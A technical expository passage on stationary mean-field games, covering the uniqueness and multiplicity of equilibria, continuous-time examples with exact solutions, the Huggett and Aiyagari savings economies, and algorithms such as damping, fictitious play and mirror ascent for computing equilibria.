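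In a two-state game, suppose the distance to the steady state of π₂ is multiplied by λ each period. The deviator's discounted time is then distributed as a weighted average of μ₁ and μ₂, with weight (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) on μ₁. For γ = 0.9, this weight is 10% if agents reach the steady state in one period (λ = 0), 36% if λ = 0.8, and 92% if λ = 0.99. In the last case, the optimality of π₁ implies very little about how π₁ compares with π₂ in the long run.

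One can repair the proof by changing what the population distribution measures. Let every agent start from a fixed distribution ν, and define its *discounted occupation frequencies* as

z(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

An agent's discounted value is then Σz(s,a)r(s,a,μ)/(1 − γ), which is linear in z, as the average reward was. If we define μ(s) as Σₐ z(s,a), a deviator who uses π₂ has the frequencies z₂, and the same four steps still apply.

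This changes the equilibrium concept, but the new condition on the frequencies, μ = γΓ(μ,π) + (1 − γ)ν, is the consistency condition of the online market. The repaired proof therefore applies to models in which agents discount the future only because they may leave. If they are also impatient, the discount factor is smaller than the survival probability, and the proof fails again.

For example, suppose agents in the crowding game survive with probability 0.9 and all newcomers arrive at site 1. The only equilibrium is still an even split, with about 43% of surviving agents targeting site 1. *Some Remarks on the Asymptotic Behavior of Mean Field Games of Controls* (Graber, Matter and Rosengartner, 2026) studies a continuous-time system with the same structure, in which agents leave and newcomers arrive at the discount rate.

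Some games with ordinary discounting have unique equilibria for other reasons. Höfer (2026) proves in *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods* that Lasry–Lions monotonicity is enough for uniqueness when agents steer a randomly moving position at quadratic cost. In that model the population is densest where expected future costs are lowest, which gives the extra term from discounting the right sign. *On the long-time behavior of mean field game systems* (2025) proves uniqueness for small discount rates, and *On Monotonicity in Mean Field Games Induced by Discount Factor Transformations* (2026) proves it under its own monotonicity assumptions.

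### Static population games and stability

Elokda and colleagues' reduction to a static game suggests another uniqueness condition. Let y list the share of each group that makes each choice, and let F(y) list the corresponding payoffs. If Σ(y₁ − y₂)[F(y₁) − F(y₂)] < 0 whenever y₁ and y₂ differ, the static game has only one Nash equilibrium, by the same two-inequality argument. Game theorists call such games strictly *contractive* or *stable*.

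This is harder to satisfy than the Lasry–Lions condition. In the reduced game, y includes the policy as well as the distribution, and the payoffs include the values of single-stage deviations and the net inflows into each state. Rewards that discourage crowding don't guarantee that the inequality holds for all of these together. The crowding game has many equilibrium policies, so it violates the inequality.

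Elokda and colleagues also use the reduction to model how policies and states evolve together when agents revise their behaviour gradually. Suppose that agents in a smoothed two-site game ignore their current site, and that each period a share η of them reconsider their policy, treating the current population as permanent. If m is the share of agents at site 1 and F is the loop from the previous section, next period's share is (1 − η)m + ηF(m).

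In the crowding game, the even split is stable if η(1 + 0.288/τ) is below 2. At τ = 0.1, this condition holds when fewer than about 52% of agents reconsider in each period. The cycles that appear when everyone reconsiders every period therefore occur because all agents react at the same time. In the gathering game, the even split is unstable at every η when τ is below 0.288.

### The equilibria of the gathering game

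In the gathering game, every agent prefers and targets site 1 when more than half the population is there. Since 10% miss, the share at site 1 settles at 0.9. By symmetry, a share of 0.1 is also an equilibrium, and so is 0.5, where agents are indifferent between the sites. No other share is an equilibrium.

With smoothing, the equilibria solve

m = 0.1 + 0.8/(1 + exp[−0.72(2m − 1)/τ]).

| Temperature τ | Equilibrium shares at site 1 |
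|---|---|
| 0 (exact optimisation) | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.103, 0.5, 0.897 |
| 0.2 | 0.17, 0.5, 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.26, 0.5, 0.74 |
| 0.288 and above | 0.5 |

The outer equilibria move inwards as agents become more random, and they merge with the even split at τ = 0.288. The even split is then the only equilibrium, and it is the worst of the three for the agents. Ignoring any entropy bonus, the average reward per period is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in the outer equilibria of the original game and 0.5 at the even split. Smoothing this game enough to make its equilibrium unique therefore selects the even split, which is unstable in the original game.

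*Bench-MFG* includes a similar game with two bars on a beach and agents who like crowds. It reports exactly two stationary equilibria when the attraction of crowds is strong enough, one with everyone at the first bar and one with everyone at the second. If the bars are equally attractive and agents can stay where they are, an even split between the bars also satisfies both equilibrium conditions.

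### The largest and smallest equilibrium

The gathering game has *strategic complementarities*, meaning that agents are more inclined to move to high states when others are in high states. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (2010) proves that such games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium among those in which an agent's action rises with its state. The proof uses Tarski's theorem, which guarantees fixed points for increasing maps even when they are not continuous.

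If each population has a single best response, one can find these two equilibria by iteration. When every agent starts in the highest state, the population can only fall, and because the map is increasing, it never falls below any equilibrium. It therefore converges to the largest one. Starting with every agent in the lowest state gives the smallest. If both runs converge to the same equilibrium, it is unique. In the smoothed gathering game, the runs end at 0.897 and 0.103 when τ = 0.1, but both end at ½ when τ = 0.3.

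*Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities* (Dianetti, Federico and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for firms that affect one another through the price of their product. It computes the largest and smallest equilibria numerically to study how strongly the firms must interact for several equilibria to appear.

### What can be predicted when there are several

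When the equilibrium is unique, a model gives a single prediction for the effect of a change such as a tax. Light and Weintraub point out that, without uniqueness, earlier applied work mostly analysed whichever equilibrium an algorithm found, or one with a particular structure. The predictions often depended on which equilibrium was chosen.

With complementarities, the largest and smallest equilibria still give reliable bounds. If a change in a parameter makes agents more inclined to move up, both rise or stay the same, but equilibria in between can fall. For example, suppose agents at site 1 of the original gathering game receive a bonus b. The middle equilibrium is where m + b = 1 − m, so a bonus of 0.2 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4. The bonus makes site 1 as attractive as site 2 with fewer agents there.

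The bonus has no effect on the outer equilibria while b is below 0.8. If 90% of agents are at site 2, a newcomer to site 1 earns 0.1 + b, which is still less than the 0.9 available at site 2. Once b exceeds 0.8, the equilibrium at site 2 disappears and everyone targets site 1. If the bonus then ends, agents who treat the current population as permanent stay at site 1, so a temporary bonus can have a permanent effect.

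Stability can rule out some equilibria. In the infection game, the infection-free equilibrium is unstable, so I would predict the equilibrium with about 17% infected unless the population is completely isolated. In the gathering game, stability rules out the even split but does not determine at which of the two sites people gather.

If agents expect the current population to persist, the starting distribution determines which equilibrium is reached. A population that starts above ½ goes to 0.9, and one that starts below ½ goes to 0.1. Suppose instead that 90% are at site 1 and everyone expects all the others to target site 2. Next period 90% will be at site 2, so targeting it is optimal and the expectation is correct. With foresight, the population can therefore end up mostly at either site from any starting distribution, so predicting the outcome also requires knowing what agents expect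 of one another.

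## The same game in continuous time

In many models agents move continuously along a line instead of jumping between a few states once per period. The two equilibrium conditions are the same, but each takes the form of a differential equation. The best response solves a *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*, and the steady-state population solves a *Fokker–Planck equation*. In most of this literature, agents minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

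### The two equations

Suppose an agent at position X chooses a velocity a, while noise also pushes it around:

dX = a dt + √2 dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. Over a short time h, steering moves the agent by ah, and noise adds a shock with mean 0 and variance 2h. The agent's cost per unit of time is ½a² for steering plus f(x,m) for being at x, where m is the population density. The agent minimises its long-run average cost, λ.

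Let v(x) be a relative cost, so that v(x) − v(y) is the extra amount an agent pays in total for starting at x instead of y. To see how v changes over a short step, treat the shock as +√(2h) or −√(2h) with equal probability. The expected value of v after the step is then approximately

v(x) + h[a v′(x) + v″(x)].

The term av′ is the effect of steering, and v″ is the effect of noise. Where v curves upwards, a bad shock raises the cost by more than a good shock lowers it.

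During the step the agent pays (½a² + f)h, and λh of this is the average it would pay anywhere. The Bellman equation is therefore

v(x) = minₐ { (½a² + f − λ)h + v(x) + h[a v′(x) + v″(x)] }.

We cancel v(x) and divide by h. The terms in a are ½a² + av′, whose derivative is zero at a = −v′. The agent steers downhill on v, and faster where v is steeper. Substituting this choice gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

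λ = v″ − ½(v′)² + f(x,m).

With discounting, ρv replaces λ, where ρ is the discount rate. A discount factor of 0.9 per unit of time corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.105. Under average cost, we have to solve for λ together with v and m.

For the population, consider the net flow of agents past x from left to right. Steering contributes a(x)m(x). Noise pushes agents either way with equal probability, so more of them cross from the denser side than from the thinner side, which contributes −m′(x). The density stays constant if the same flow passes every point. This is the stationary Fokker–Planck equation:

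(am − m′)′ = 0.

On an infinite line no agents arrive from infinity, so the flow is zero everywhere and m′ = am = −v′m. The solution is m(x) = e^(−v(x))/Z, where the constant Z makes the total population 1, and agents are most common where v is lowest.

The pair of equations also reduces to one. If φ = √m, then

−2φ″ + fφ = λφ,

which has the form of the Schrödinger equation in quantum physics. This depends on the quadratic cost of steering, and *Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2017) presents games with that cost as a good entry point to the field for physicists.

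### A game with an exact solution

Let the cost of position be

f(x,m) = ½kx² + α log m(x).

A positive k pulls agents towards the origin. Crowds repel if α is positive and attract if it is negative.

Try v(x) = ½cx² with c > 0. Agents then steer towards the origin at speed c|x|, and the Fokker–Planck equation gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/c. Its logarithm is −½cx² + ½log(c/2π), so the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation becomes

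λ = c − ½c²x² + ½kx² − ½αcx² + ½α log(c/2π).

This has to hold at every x, so the x² terms must cancel:

c² + αc − k = 0.

The remaining terms give λ = c + ½α log(c/2π).

| Pull k | Crowd effect α | c | Population variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 (repels) | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.5 (attracts) | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67, centred anywhere |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 or 0.5 | 1 or 2 |

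We can also get the quadratic from the usual loop. If the population is normal with variance 1/c₀, an agent faces the cost ½(k − αc₀)x² plus a constant, and its best response has c = √(k − αc₀). Setting c = c₀ gives the same equation. The loop is undefined for some populations because no best response exists. With k = 1 and α = 1.5, for example, the density of a population with variance below 1.5 falls so fast with distance from the centre that an agent can lower its cost without limit by moving further away.

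In the fourth row, nothing ties the population to the origin. If v = ½c(x − b)², every term depends only on x − b, so b can be any number and there are infinitely many equilibria. Agents stay near b only because other agents are there. If k = 0 and crowds do not attract, nothing holds the population together, so there is no equilibrium.

In the last row agents dislike the origin but like being near each other, and there are two equilibria with different spreads. *The local Turnpike Property in Mean Field Control and Games* (2025) gives a stability condition that distinguishes such equilibria. In its example the cost of position is g(M)x², where M is the population's average squared position. An equilibrium occurs wherever the curve g(M) meets 1/(2M²), and it is stable if g crosses from below as M increases. Stability here means that time-varying equilibria that start and end near the steady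 state can stay near it. For normal populations, the cost in the last row corresponds to g(M) = 0.75/M − 0.25. This curve crosses from below at M = 1 and from above at M = 2, so in a game with that g only the tighter population meets the stability condition.

Discounting at rate ρ changes the quadratic to c² + (α + ρ)c − k = 0. This spreads the population as much as adding ρ to α would, because impatient agents put less effort into steering back. The solution approaches the average-cost one as ρ goes to zero. Graber and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for a class of games with monotone costs, including games in which agents respond to each other's velocities as well as positions.

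### Guéant's reference case and a linear-quadratic relative

This type of example comes from Guéant (2009), *A reference case for mean field games models*, which combines a quadratic cost of steering with a logarithmic utility. The crowd term is −log m, so α = −1 and agents prefer crowded places. Costs are discounted, and the model allows any number of dimensions. The paper also studies two notions of stability for the logarithmic case.

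Bardi (2012), in *Explicit Solutions of Some Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games*, reports that Guéant's model has exactly one normal equilibrium when there is a pull towards a preferred position and a continuum of them without that pull, as in the example above. Bardi notes that the model is not derived from a game with N players. A finite set of agents has no density at a point, so a finite version would have to average over a neighbourhood.

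Bardi's own model avoids this by letting agents respond only to averages over the population. In a simple version, an agent at x pays

½a² + ½k(x − h)² + β(x − h)(μ − r),

where μ is the population mean, h is the agent's preferred position and r is a reference position for the others. If β is positive, an agent pays for being displaced in the same direction as the population, so imitation is costly. If β is negative, imitation pays. The equilibrium population is normal with

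mean μ = (kh + βr)/(k + β) and variance 1/√k.

Here the interaction changes only the mean of the population, whereas in the logarithmic game it changes the spread. With k = 1, h = 0 and r = 1, the mean is ½ for β = 1 and −1 for β = −½. At β = −1 an agent's best position is always one unit to the left of the population mean, so no normal equilibrium exists. If instead h = r, the best position at β = −1 is the population mean, so every mean gives an equilibrium.

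Bardi proves that the equilibrium is unique among all solutions, normal or not, when β ≥ 0. Uniqueness does not carry over to small numbers of players. With two players and β = k, any pair of mean positions that adds up to h + r gives an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Only one of them gives both players the same distribution, and that distribution is also the mean-field equilibrium for β = k.

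### When crowds repel

Explicit solutions are rare, so most results establish only existence and uniqueness. As Bardi describes it, Lasry and Lions's stationary theory puts agents on a torus, a space that wraps around in every direction, so they cannot escape to infinity. The cost of steering has to grow faster than linearly with velocity. If costs are monotone, comparing two equilibria as in the previous section proves uniqueness.

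Barker, Degond and Wolfram (2019), in *Comparing the Best Reply Strategy and Mean Field Games*, prove a corresponding theorem for a bounded region that agents cannot leave. Steering costs ½|a|², and the cost of being at a position must increase with the density there. Differences in cost due to density must also be able to outweigh those due to position. A logarithmic crowd cost always meets this condition, since log m ranges from −∞ to ∞. On an interval of length 1, a crowd cost of m² meets it if the other costs vary by less than 1 between positions.

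The proof uses m = e^(−v)/Z to eliminate the density. This leaves one equation for v with two unknown constants, λ and Z. For each pair of constants the equation has one solution, and that solution decreases as either constant rises. Barker and colleagues can therefore use the intermediate value theorem to find the constants one at a time, and each has only one possible value.

They also compare these agents with myopic ones, who move down the slope of the current cost f without looking ahead. In the logarithmic game with α = 1, the distribution of myopic agents is normal with variance 2/k.

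| Pull k | Variance, forward-looking | Variance, myopic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Barker and colleagues say the myopic population is tighter because its agents ignore the congestion they are about to cause. That fits the last row, but when the pull is weak, the myopic population is more spread out. Looking ahead also matters when two wells are equally deep but differ in width. Myopic agents reach the same density in both, while forward-looking agents reach a higher density in the wider one.

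### When crowds attract

If agents prefer to be near each other, the monotonicity argument fails and even the existence of an equilibrium is harder to prove. *Mountain-Pass Solutions for Second-Order Ergodic Mean-Field Game Systems* (Kong, Tong and Zeng, 2026) studies agents in n-dimensional space whose cost of position is −mᵖ, with p > 0. Nothing pulls the agents towards any particular point, so only their attraction to each other can hold a cluster together.

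Equilibria of this game are critical points of an energy, which is the population's total effort minus a measure of its gain from crowding:

∫ ½|a|² m dx − (1/(1 + p)) ∫ m^(1+p) dx.

The exponent matters because of how the two terms respond when a cluster shrinks. If every distance shrinks by a factor t, the density gradients become steeper, and holding the cluster together takes t² times as much effort. The gain from crowding grows by a factor t^(np). There are three cases:

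- **p < 2/n.** Effort grows faster as the cluster shrinks, so there is a width at which the energy is lowest. Kong and colleagues credit Cirant and Cesaroni with proving that a lowest-energy equilibrium exists in this range. In one dimension with a cost of −m, the equation for φ gives m(x) = 1/(16 cosh²(x/8)), a cluster with a standard deviation of about 7.3 that can sit anywhere.
- **p = 2/n.** Both terms grow at the same rate, so a cluster that is in balance at one width is in balance at every width. In one dimension with a cost of −gm², this happens only for g = 3π²/2 ≈ 14.8. Kong and colleagues vary the total population instead of g, and find that no equilibrium exists when it is below a critical size.
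- **p > 2/n.** The gain from crowding grows faster, so the energy has no minimum. It falls without limit as the cluster collapses to a point.

The 2026 result concerns the last case in n ≥ 2 dimensions, with p below 2/(n − 2) if n > 2. As a widely spread population contracts, the energy first rises and then falls. Every continuous path from a spread-out population to a very concentrated one must therefore cross a ridge. The lowest point at which a path can cross is a *mountain pass*, and Kong and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists at that energy for every population size. Their theorem also covers other costs of steering, with different thresholds for p.

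A mountain pass can be an equilibrium because the definition requires only that no single agent gains by steering differently, not that the population as a whole minimises its energy. The theorem does not establish that the equilibrium is stable, and there is some reason to doubt that it is, since slightly widening or narrowing the cluster lowers the energy.

### Pushing the state instead of steering it

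A firm that adjusts its inventory or capacity may pay for the size of each adjustment rather than its speed, which makes its problem one of *singular control*. The best policy is usually to do nothing while the state lies between two thresholds and to push it back when it goes outside them.

*Stationary Ergodic Mean-Field Games of Constrained Singular Controls* (Ferrari, Lempa and colleagues, 2026) considers agents who can act only at random times, such as when a market is liquid or an inspector visits. These opportunities arrive at a constant average rate. Agents maximise their long-run average profit. When an opportunity comes, an agent outside the thresholds moves to the nearer one. Until then it can drift further out, so some of the population is always beyond the thresholds.

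For example, suppose the state moves only by the noise √2 dW, the thresholds are 0 and 2, and opportunities arrive four times per unit of time. The density is constant between the thresholds and falls off as e^(−2d) at a distance d beyond either one. The part inside has a relative mass of 2 and each tail has ½, so a third of the agents are outside at any time. More frequent opportunities shorten the tails. (Ferrari and colleagues assume a mean-reverting state, for which the density has a similar but more complicated formula.)

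The population affects each agent through a single number, such as a price index that depends on average productivity. Ferrari and colleagues prove that both thresholds fall as this number rises. The map from this number to the one produced by the resulting population is then decreasing, so it has only one fixed point. They apply this result to firms that can buy capacity and sell it back at a loss.

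Cannerozzi (2026), in *Stationary Mean-Field Singular Control of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, uses a mean-field game to solve a problem with one decision-maker. A firm's inventory is subject to random shocks and tends to drift back towards zero, and the firm can add or remove stock at any time. The firm wants its inventory to be near a target and to vary little. It also wants the long-run mean θ to be near a second target θ̄, so its cost includes the term ½ψ(θ − θ̄)², where ψ is a weight.

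Every policy changes θ, which makes the problem difficult. In the associated game, an agent treats θ as fixed but pays an additional ψ(θ − θ̄) for each unit of stock. This charge is the marginal cost of raising the mean, so the agent accounts for its effect on θ without calculating it. Cannerozzi proves that an equilibrium exists if the penalty for distance from the mean has a smaller weight than the penalty for distance from the inventory target. In this equilibrium, the firm keeps its stock between two fixed barriers, and no other pair gives an equilibrium. The policy is also optimal for the original problem, at least among policies that keep the average squared inventory bounded.

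### The Huggett and Aiyagari savings economies

Macroeconomists call the savings model described earlier, in which government debt is the only asset, the *Huggett economy*. The *Aiyagari economy* adds firms that use capital. Höfer treats both as stationary mean-field games in which households affect one another only through prices.

A household's state is its wealth b and its income z. Income jumps between finitely many levels with a mean of 1. The household chooses its consumption q, cannot borrow, and maximises discounted utility u(q). If r is the interest rate and T the tax rate, its value satisfies

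ρv(b,z) = max over q of { u(q) + v_b(b,z)[rb + (1 − T)z − q] } + Σ κ(z,z′)[v(b,z′) − v(b,z)],

where v_b is the derivative with respect to wealth and the sum runs over the other income levels z′. The bracket after v_b is the amount saved per unit of time. The sum accounts for jumps in income, which occur at the rates κ(z,z′), and replaces the noise term v″. At the best choice, u′(q) = v_b, so the last unit of consumption is worth as much as a unit of saving. A household with no wealth cannot consume more than its after-tax income.

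Let A(r) be the average wealth in the steady-state population. As before, taxes pay the interest on the debt, so rA(r) = T in equilibrium. The sign of T determines how households affect one another, because r = T/A:

- If the government runs a surplus before interest (T > 0), more saving by others lowers the interest rate, which usually discourages saving. This resembles the crowding game.
- If it runs a deficit (T < 0), the interest rate is negative, and more saving by others brings it closer to zero. That usually encourages saving, as in the gathering game.

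Höfer proves that both economies have exactly one equilibrium for a given positive surplus. For small enough deficits, the number of equilibria is even, and for any even number, some Huggett economy has that many equilibria.

This example shows why there are two equilibria. Suppose utility is logarithmic, ρ is 5% per year, and income switches between 0.5 and 1.5 at a rate of 0.1 per year. A high-income household with no wealth faces a 0.1 chance per year that its marginal utility triples, which makes saving worth an extra 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 20% per year. The household saves if r + 20% exceeds 5%, so nobody holds wealth when r is −15% or lower. Without taxes, rA(r) is therefore zero at r = −15%, negative between −15% and 0, and zero again at r = 0. With logarithmic utility, taxes scale all wealth by 1 − T, so a small deficit gives at least two equilibria. One has r just below zero and a large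 debt, and the other has r near −15% and very little debt.

The two equilibria also have different price levels. The price level is the government's initial debt, a fixed sum of money, divided by the real value of that debt, so prices are much higher in the equilibrium with little real debt. Höfer studies deficits because primary deficits have been prominent in US data since 1970, whereas models with a single representative household allow only surpluses in a steady state.

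These results assume that households can move from any income level to any other, that taxes are proportional to income, and that marginal utility falls from infinity to zero as consumption rises. Höfer proves under these assumptions that the steady-state distribution is unique and has bounded wealth whenever r is below ρ, provided that utility also satisfies a condition at high consumption. This condition excludes exponential utility, under which some households would accumulate wealth forever even with r below ρ. As r approaches ρ, average wealth goes to infinity.

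Whether saving rises with the interest rate depends on the utility function. Höfer shows that, under constant relative risk aversion, A(r) is increasing if the coefficient of risk aversion is at most 1 (a coefficient of exactly 1 is logarithmic utility). For every higher coefficient, there is an economy in which A(r) is not increasing.

In the Aiyagari economy, wealth consists of government debt plus capital K, and output is K^s L^(1−s), where L is labour and s is capital's share of income. With L = 1, competition between firms sets

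r = sK^(s−1) − δ and the wage at (1 − s)K^s,

where δ is the depreciation rate. Households now respond to two prices, but both depend on K, so the search is still over one number. For example, if s = ⅓, δ = 5% and r = 3%, then K is about 8.5 and the wage about 1.36. Households' saving at these prices must then equal K plus the debt. As s goes to zero capital becomes unimportant, and Höfer proves that the equilibria converge to those of the Huggett economy.

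## Finding an equilibrium and checking the result

The basic way to compute an equilibrium is to guess a population and run the loop until it settles. With a step size λ between 0 and 1, the algorithm is:

1. Start from any distribution μ₀.
2. Hold μₖ fixed, compute Q by value iteration, and take a best response πₖ, exact or softmax.
3. Compute next period's population, νₖ = Γ(μₖ,πₖ).
4. Stop if the pair (μₖ,πₖ) passes the two tests below.
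5. Otherwise set μₖ₊₁ = (1 − λ)μₖ + λνₖ and return to step 2.

Plain iteration has λ = 1, and a smaller λ is called *damping*.

### Two numbers to report

An equilibrium has to satisfy two conditions, so an analyst should report two numbers for the final pair:

- **The consistency gap,** ‖μ − Γ(μ,π)‖₁, which takes one multiplication to compute.
- **The exploitability of π at μ,** max over π′ of V(μ,π′) − V(μ,π). Value iteration gives the first term, and a set of linear equations gives the second.

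The exploitability and the gap are both zero exactly when (μ,π) is an equilibrium, but either can be zero without the other. Suppose 90% of agents in the crowding game are at site 1. If everyone targets site 2, the policy is a best response and its exploitability is zero, but site 1's share drops to 10% next period, a gap of 1.6 out of a possible 2. If everyone targets site 1, the gap is zero, but an agent's value is −8.2 when it could be −2.44, so the exploitability is 5.76.

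Many algorithms make either the exploitability or the gap zero by construction. An exact best response in step 2 has zero exploitability at μₖ, so only the gap is informative. *Bench-MFG* and Cui and Koeppl instead evaluate each policy at the population it generates, which makes the gap zero, and report only exploitability. That works if each policy generates only one population. In the infection game, however, "nobody buys protection" has two steady states. Its exploitability is zero at the infection-free one and about 1.9 at the other, where half the agents are infected.

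A common rule is to stop when the population barely changes between iterations, but this establishes neither condition. In step 5 the population moves by λ times the gap, so a small λ makes the change small however large the gap is. With λ = 0.001, a run that starts with 90% at site 1 moves by 0.08 percentage points and would pass a tolerance of 0.1 points immediately. The population can also settle at the steady state of a bad policy if the algorithm updates the policy too slowly. For instance, if everyone keeps targeting site 1, the changes shrink toward zero while the exploitability stays at 5.76.

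Exploitability also depends on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by 1,000 would turn an exploitability of 5.76 into 0.00576 without improving the policy, so exploitability is best compared with the range of values that agents can achieve. For a softmax policy, the analyst should compute exploitability with the original rewards, because the entropy-regularised optimum has zero exploitability in the regularised problem.

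### Damping the crowding game

When the crowding game starts with 40% of the population at site 1 and uses exact best responses, that share alternates between 90% and 10% forever. With softmax at τ = 0.1, the share still oscillates, going to 74.7%, 12.2% and 89.6%, and then alternating between 10.3% and 89.7%.

Damping does cure it. A damped step moves the population as if only a share λ of agents reconsidered their policy that period, so the even split is stable under the condition found earlier,

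λ < 2/(1 + 0.288/τ),

or about 0.52 at τ = 0.1. The smoothed response is steepest at ½ and never increases, so here the condition guarantees convergence from every starting point, not just nearby ones. With λ = 0.25, the shares go from 40% to 48.7%, 49.96% and 49.999%. With λ = 0.6, the run ends in a smaller cycle, between about 38% and 62%.

No single λ works for every game, because a steeper response needs a smaller step. Light (2025) shows this in *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions*, using two-state examples in which agents have no decisions to make. For any fixed λ, one can choose transitions that depend on the population so steeply that the damped loop does not converge.

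An exact best response is infinitely steep at ½, so no constant λ is small enough to guarantee convergence. With λ = 0.1, the crowding game ends up alternating between 47.9% and 52.1%. A smaller λ brings these two values closer together but doesn't stop the alternation.

### Averaging over past populations

*Fictitious play* shrinks the band to zero by reducing the step each round. In round k it uses λ = 1/(k + 1), so μₖ is the plain average of the starting guess and all the populations computed since. Agents respond to this average instead of the latest population. Starting from 40% with exact best responses, the average moves to 65%, then 46.7%, 57.5%, 48% and 55%. Its distance from ½ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

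The last best response always sends everyone to one site, so its consistency gap at an even split is 0.8 and it is not the equilibrium policy. The analyst has to return an average policy as well, weighting each round's policy in state s by the share of agents who were in s that round. In the long run, half the rounds have 90% of agents at site 1 and everyone targeting site 1, and the other half have 90% at site 2 and everyone targeting site 2. Across all rounds, therefore, 90% of agents at site 1 and 10% of agents at site 2 were targeting site 1. This gives p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, which reproduces the even split.

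The weighting relies on balance equations that are linear in the state-action frequencies. It can therefore fail in the infection game, where an average of consistent pairs may not be consistent.

According to Akbaş and colleagues, the convergence proofs for fictitious play rest on the Lasry–Lions condition, as do those for the next method.

### Mirror ascent

Both schemes so far solve a complete decision problem in every round, whereas *policy mirror ascent* only evaluates the current policy and then shifts some probability towards the better actions. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) sets out one version, known as online mirror descent, for finite-horizon games. The algorithm adds up the Q-values from all rounds and applies softmax to the total. With a learning rate η, this multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ) in every round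 and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In the crowding game, each round raises the log-odds of targeting site 1 by 0.72η(1 − 2m). Near the even split, each round multiplies the distance from that split by 1 − 0.288η, so the method converges to it for η below about 6.9. With η = 3, the share goes from 40% to 48.4% after one round and 49.8% after two.

An advantage over softmax iteration is that the log-odds stop changing only when the two sites are equally good. If site 2 has a toll of 0.2, that happens at 60%, which is the exact equilibrium of the original game because there is no temperature to shift it.

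The version of Yardim and colleagues does keep a bias, in exchange for a convergence proof that needs no monotonicity. In each state s, the new policy is the distribution u over actions that maximises

Σₐ u(a)q(s,a) + h(u) − ‖u − π(s)‖₂²/(2η),

where q contains the action values of the current policy π, h is a strongly concave regulariser, and the last term penalises large changes. The fixed points are the equilibria of the regularised game for every η. The update is a contraction if the regulariser is strong enough relative to the game's Lipschitz constants and η is large enough. The regularisation needed is comparable to that for smoothed best responses, so the saving is in computation.

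Xie and colleagues update both the policy and the population by one small step per round. They prove that the error after T rounds is of order T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, making the error ten times smaller takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

### Lowering the temperature in stages

A high temperature λ makes the loop easy to solve but biases the answer. One compromise is to solve the game at a high λ first, then lower λ in steps, starting each solve from the previous result. The table shows this method for the crowding game with a toll of 0.2 at site 2, where the original equilibrium has 60% of the population at site 1.

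| Temperature τ | Share at site 1 | Exploitability in the original game | Largest safe step λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54.9% | 0.32 | 1 (no damping) |
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 59.7% | 0.02 | 0.067 |

The general upper bound on exploitability, τ log|A|/(1 − γ), is 2.1 at τ = 0.3, more than six times the actual value. Computing exploitability directly is therefore much more informative than quoting the bound.

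Cui and Koeppl remove the bias by another method, called *prior descent*. They penalise departures from a reference policy instead of from uniform play, run the loop for a while, make the result the new reference, and repeat. If the policy and the reference end up the same, the penalty is zero and no longer favours one action over another. They sometimes raise the temperature between rounds, reasoning that a good reference is harder to improve on, so the next policy should stay closer to it.

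### What experiments have found

Guo and colleagues tested the loop on their advertising auction with unknown rewards and transitions. The game has ten budget levels, ten possible bids and a discount factor of 0.8. In each outer round, *Q-learning* estimates the action values from simulated transitions by moving each estimate part of the way towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The naive version then picks the bid with the highest estimated value and splits ties equally. With this version, the population kept fluctuating even with 10,000 Q-learning steps per round. With softmax at a temperature of 0.25, the population settled after about ten rounds.

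That fits the crowding game, where the jump in the best response causes cycles even when the values are exact. To measure accuracy, Guo and colleagues compared the learned Q-values with those from value iteration on the known model. The relative error fell from 21% with 1,000 steps per round to 10% with 5,000, but only to 9.9% with 10,000. Both methods use softmax, so the comparison measures sampling error but not the bias from smoothing.

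Cui and Koeppl computed exploitability exactly in three small finite-horizon games over 10,000 iterations:

- In the left-right game, fictitious play converged to the equilibrium.
- In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play failed when it averaged both populations and policies, but found the exact equilibrium when it averaged only policies.
- In an epidemic game without immunity, neither form of averaging worked. Softmax iteration with a uniform reference reached an exploitability of 0.281 at its best temperature, and prior descent reached 0.068.

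At low temperatures the runs ended in cycles. Some points on a cycle had lower exploitability than the converged solutions at higher temperatures, but Cui and Koeppl object that one can't know in advance when to stop. An analyst who can compute exploitability exactly could keep the best policy found so far. That is riskier when exploitability is estimated, because the lowest estimate may be low by chance.

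Their hardest test was a taxi game too large for exact methods, so they used a neural network to estimate the Q-values. The policy oscillated between two modes, and smoothing did not help. Most states require one specific action, so a uniform policy has an exploitability of about 35, and no temperature gave both convergence and good play.

The ranking of methods also varies with the game. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) simulates a crowd moving through a concert room. After 1,000 updates without noise in the movements, fictitious play with softmax had the lowest exploitability, at about 0.53, compared with 0.66 for online mirror descent. With noise, ordinary fictitious play had the lowest, at 0.17, and the other two methods were at 0.46 and 0.48. Plain iteration oscillated at high exploitability, with or without softmax.

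### The congestion-routing test

Akbaş and colleagues test their average-reward method on a network whose users have either a good or a bad connection. Each period a user chooses a stable route for 0.50 or a cheap one for 0.20. A good connection is worth 1, and everyone loses 0.4 times the share b of users with a bad one. The chance of a good connection next period is the following figure minus 0.15b:

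| Current connection | Stable route | Cheap route |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Bad | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The temperature is 2, well above the 0.793 that their theorem requires. Starting from an even split, the iteration converged in 20 rounds to 76.2% good and 23.8% bad connections.

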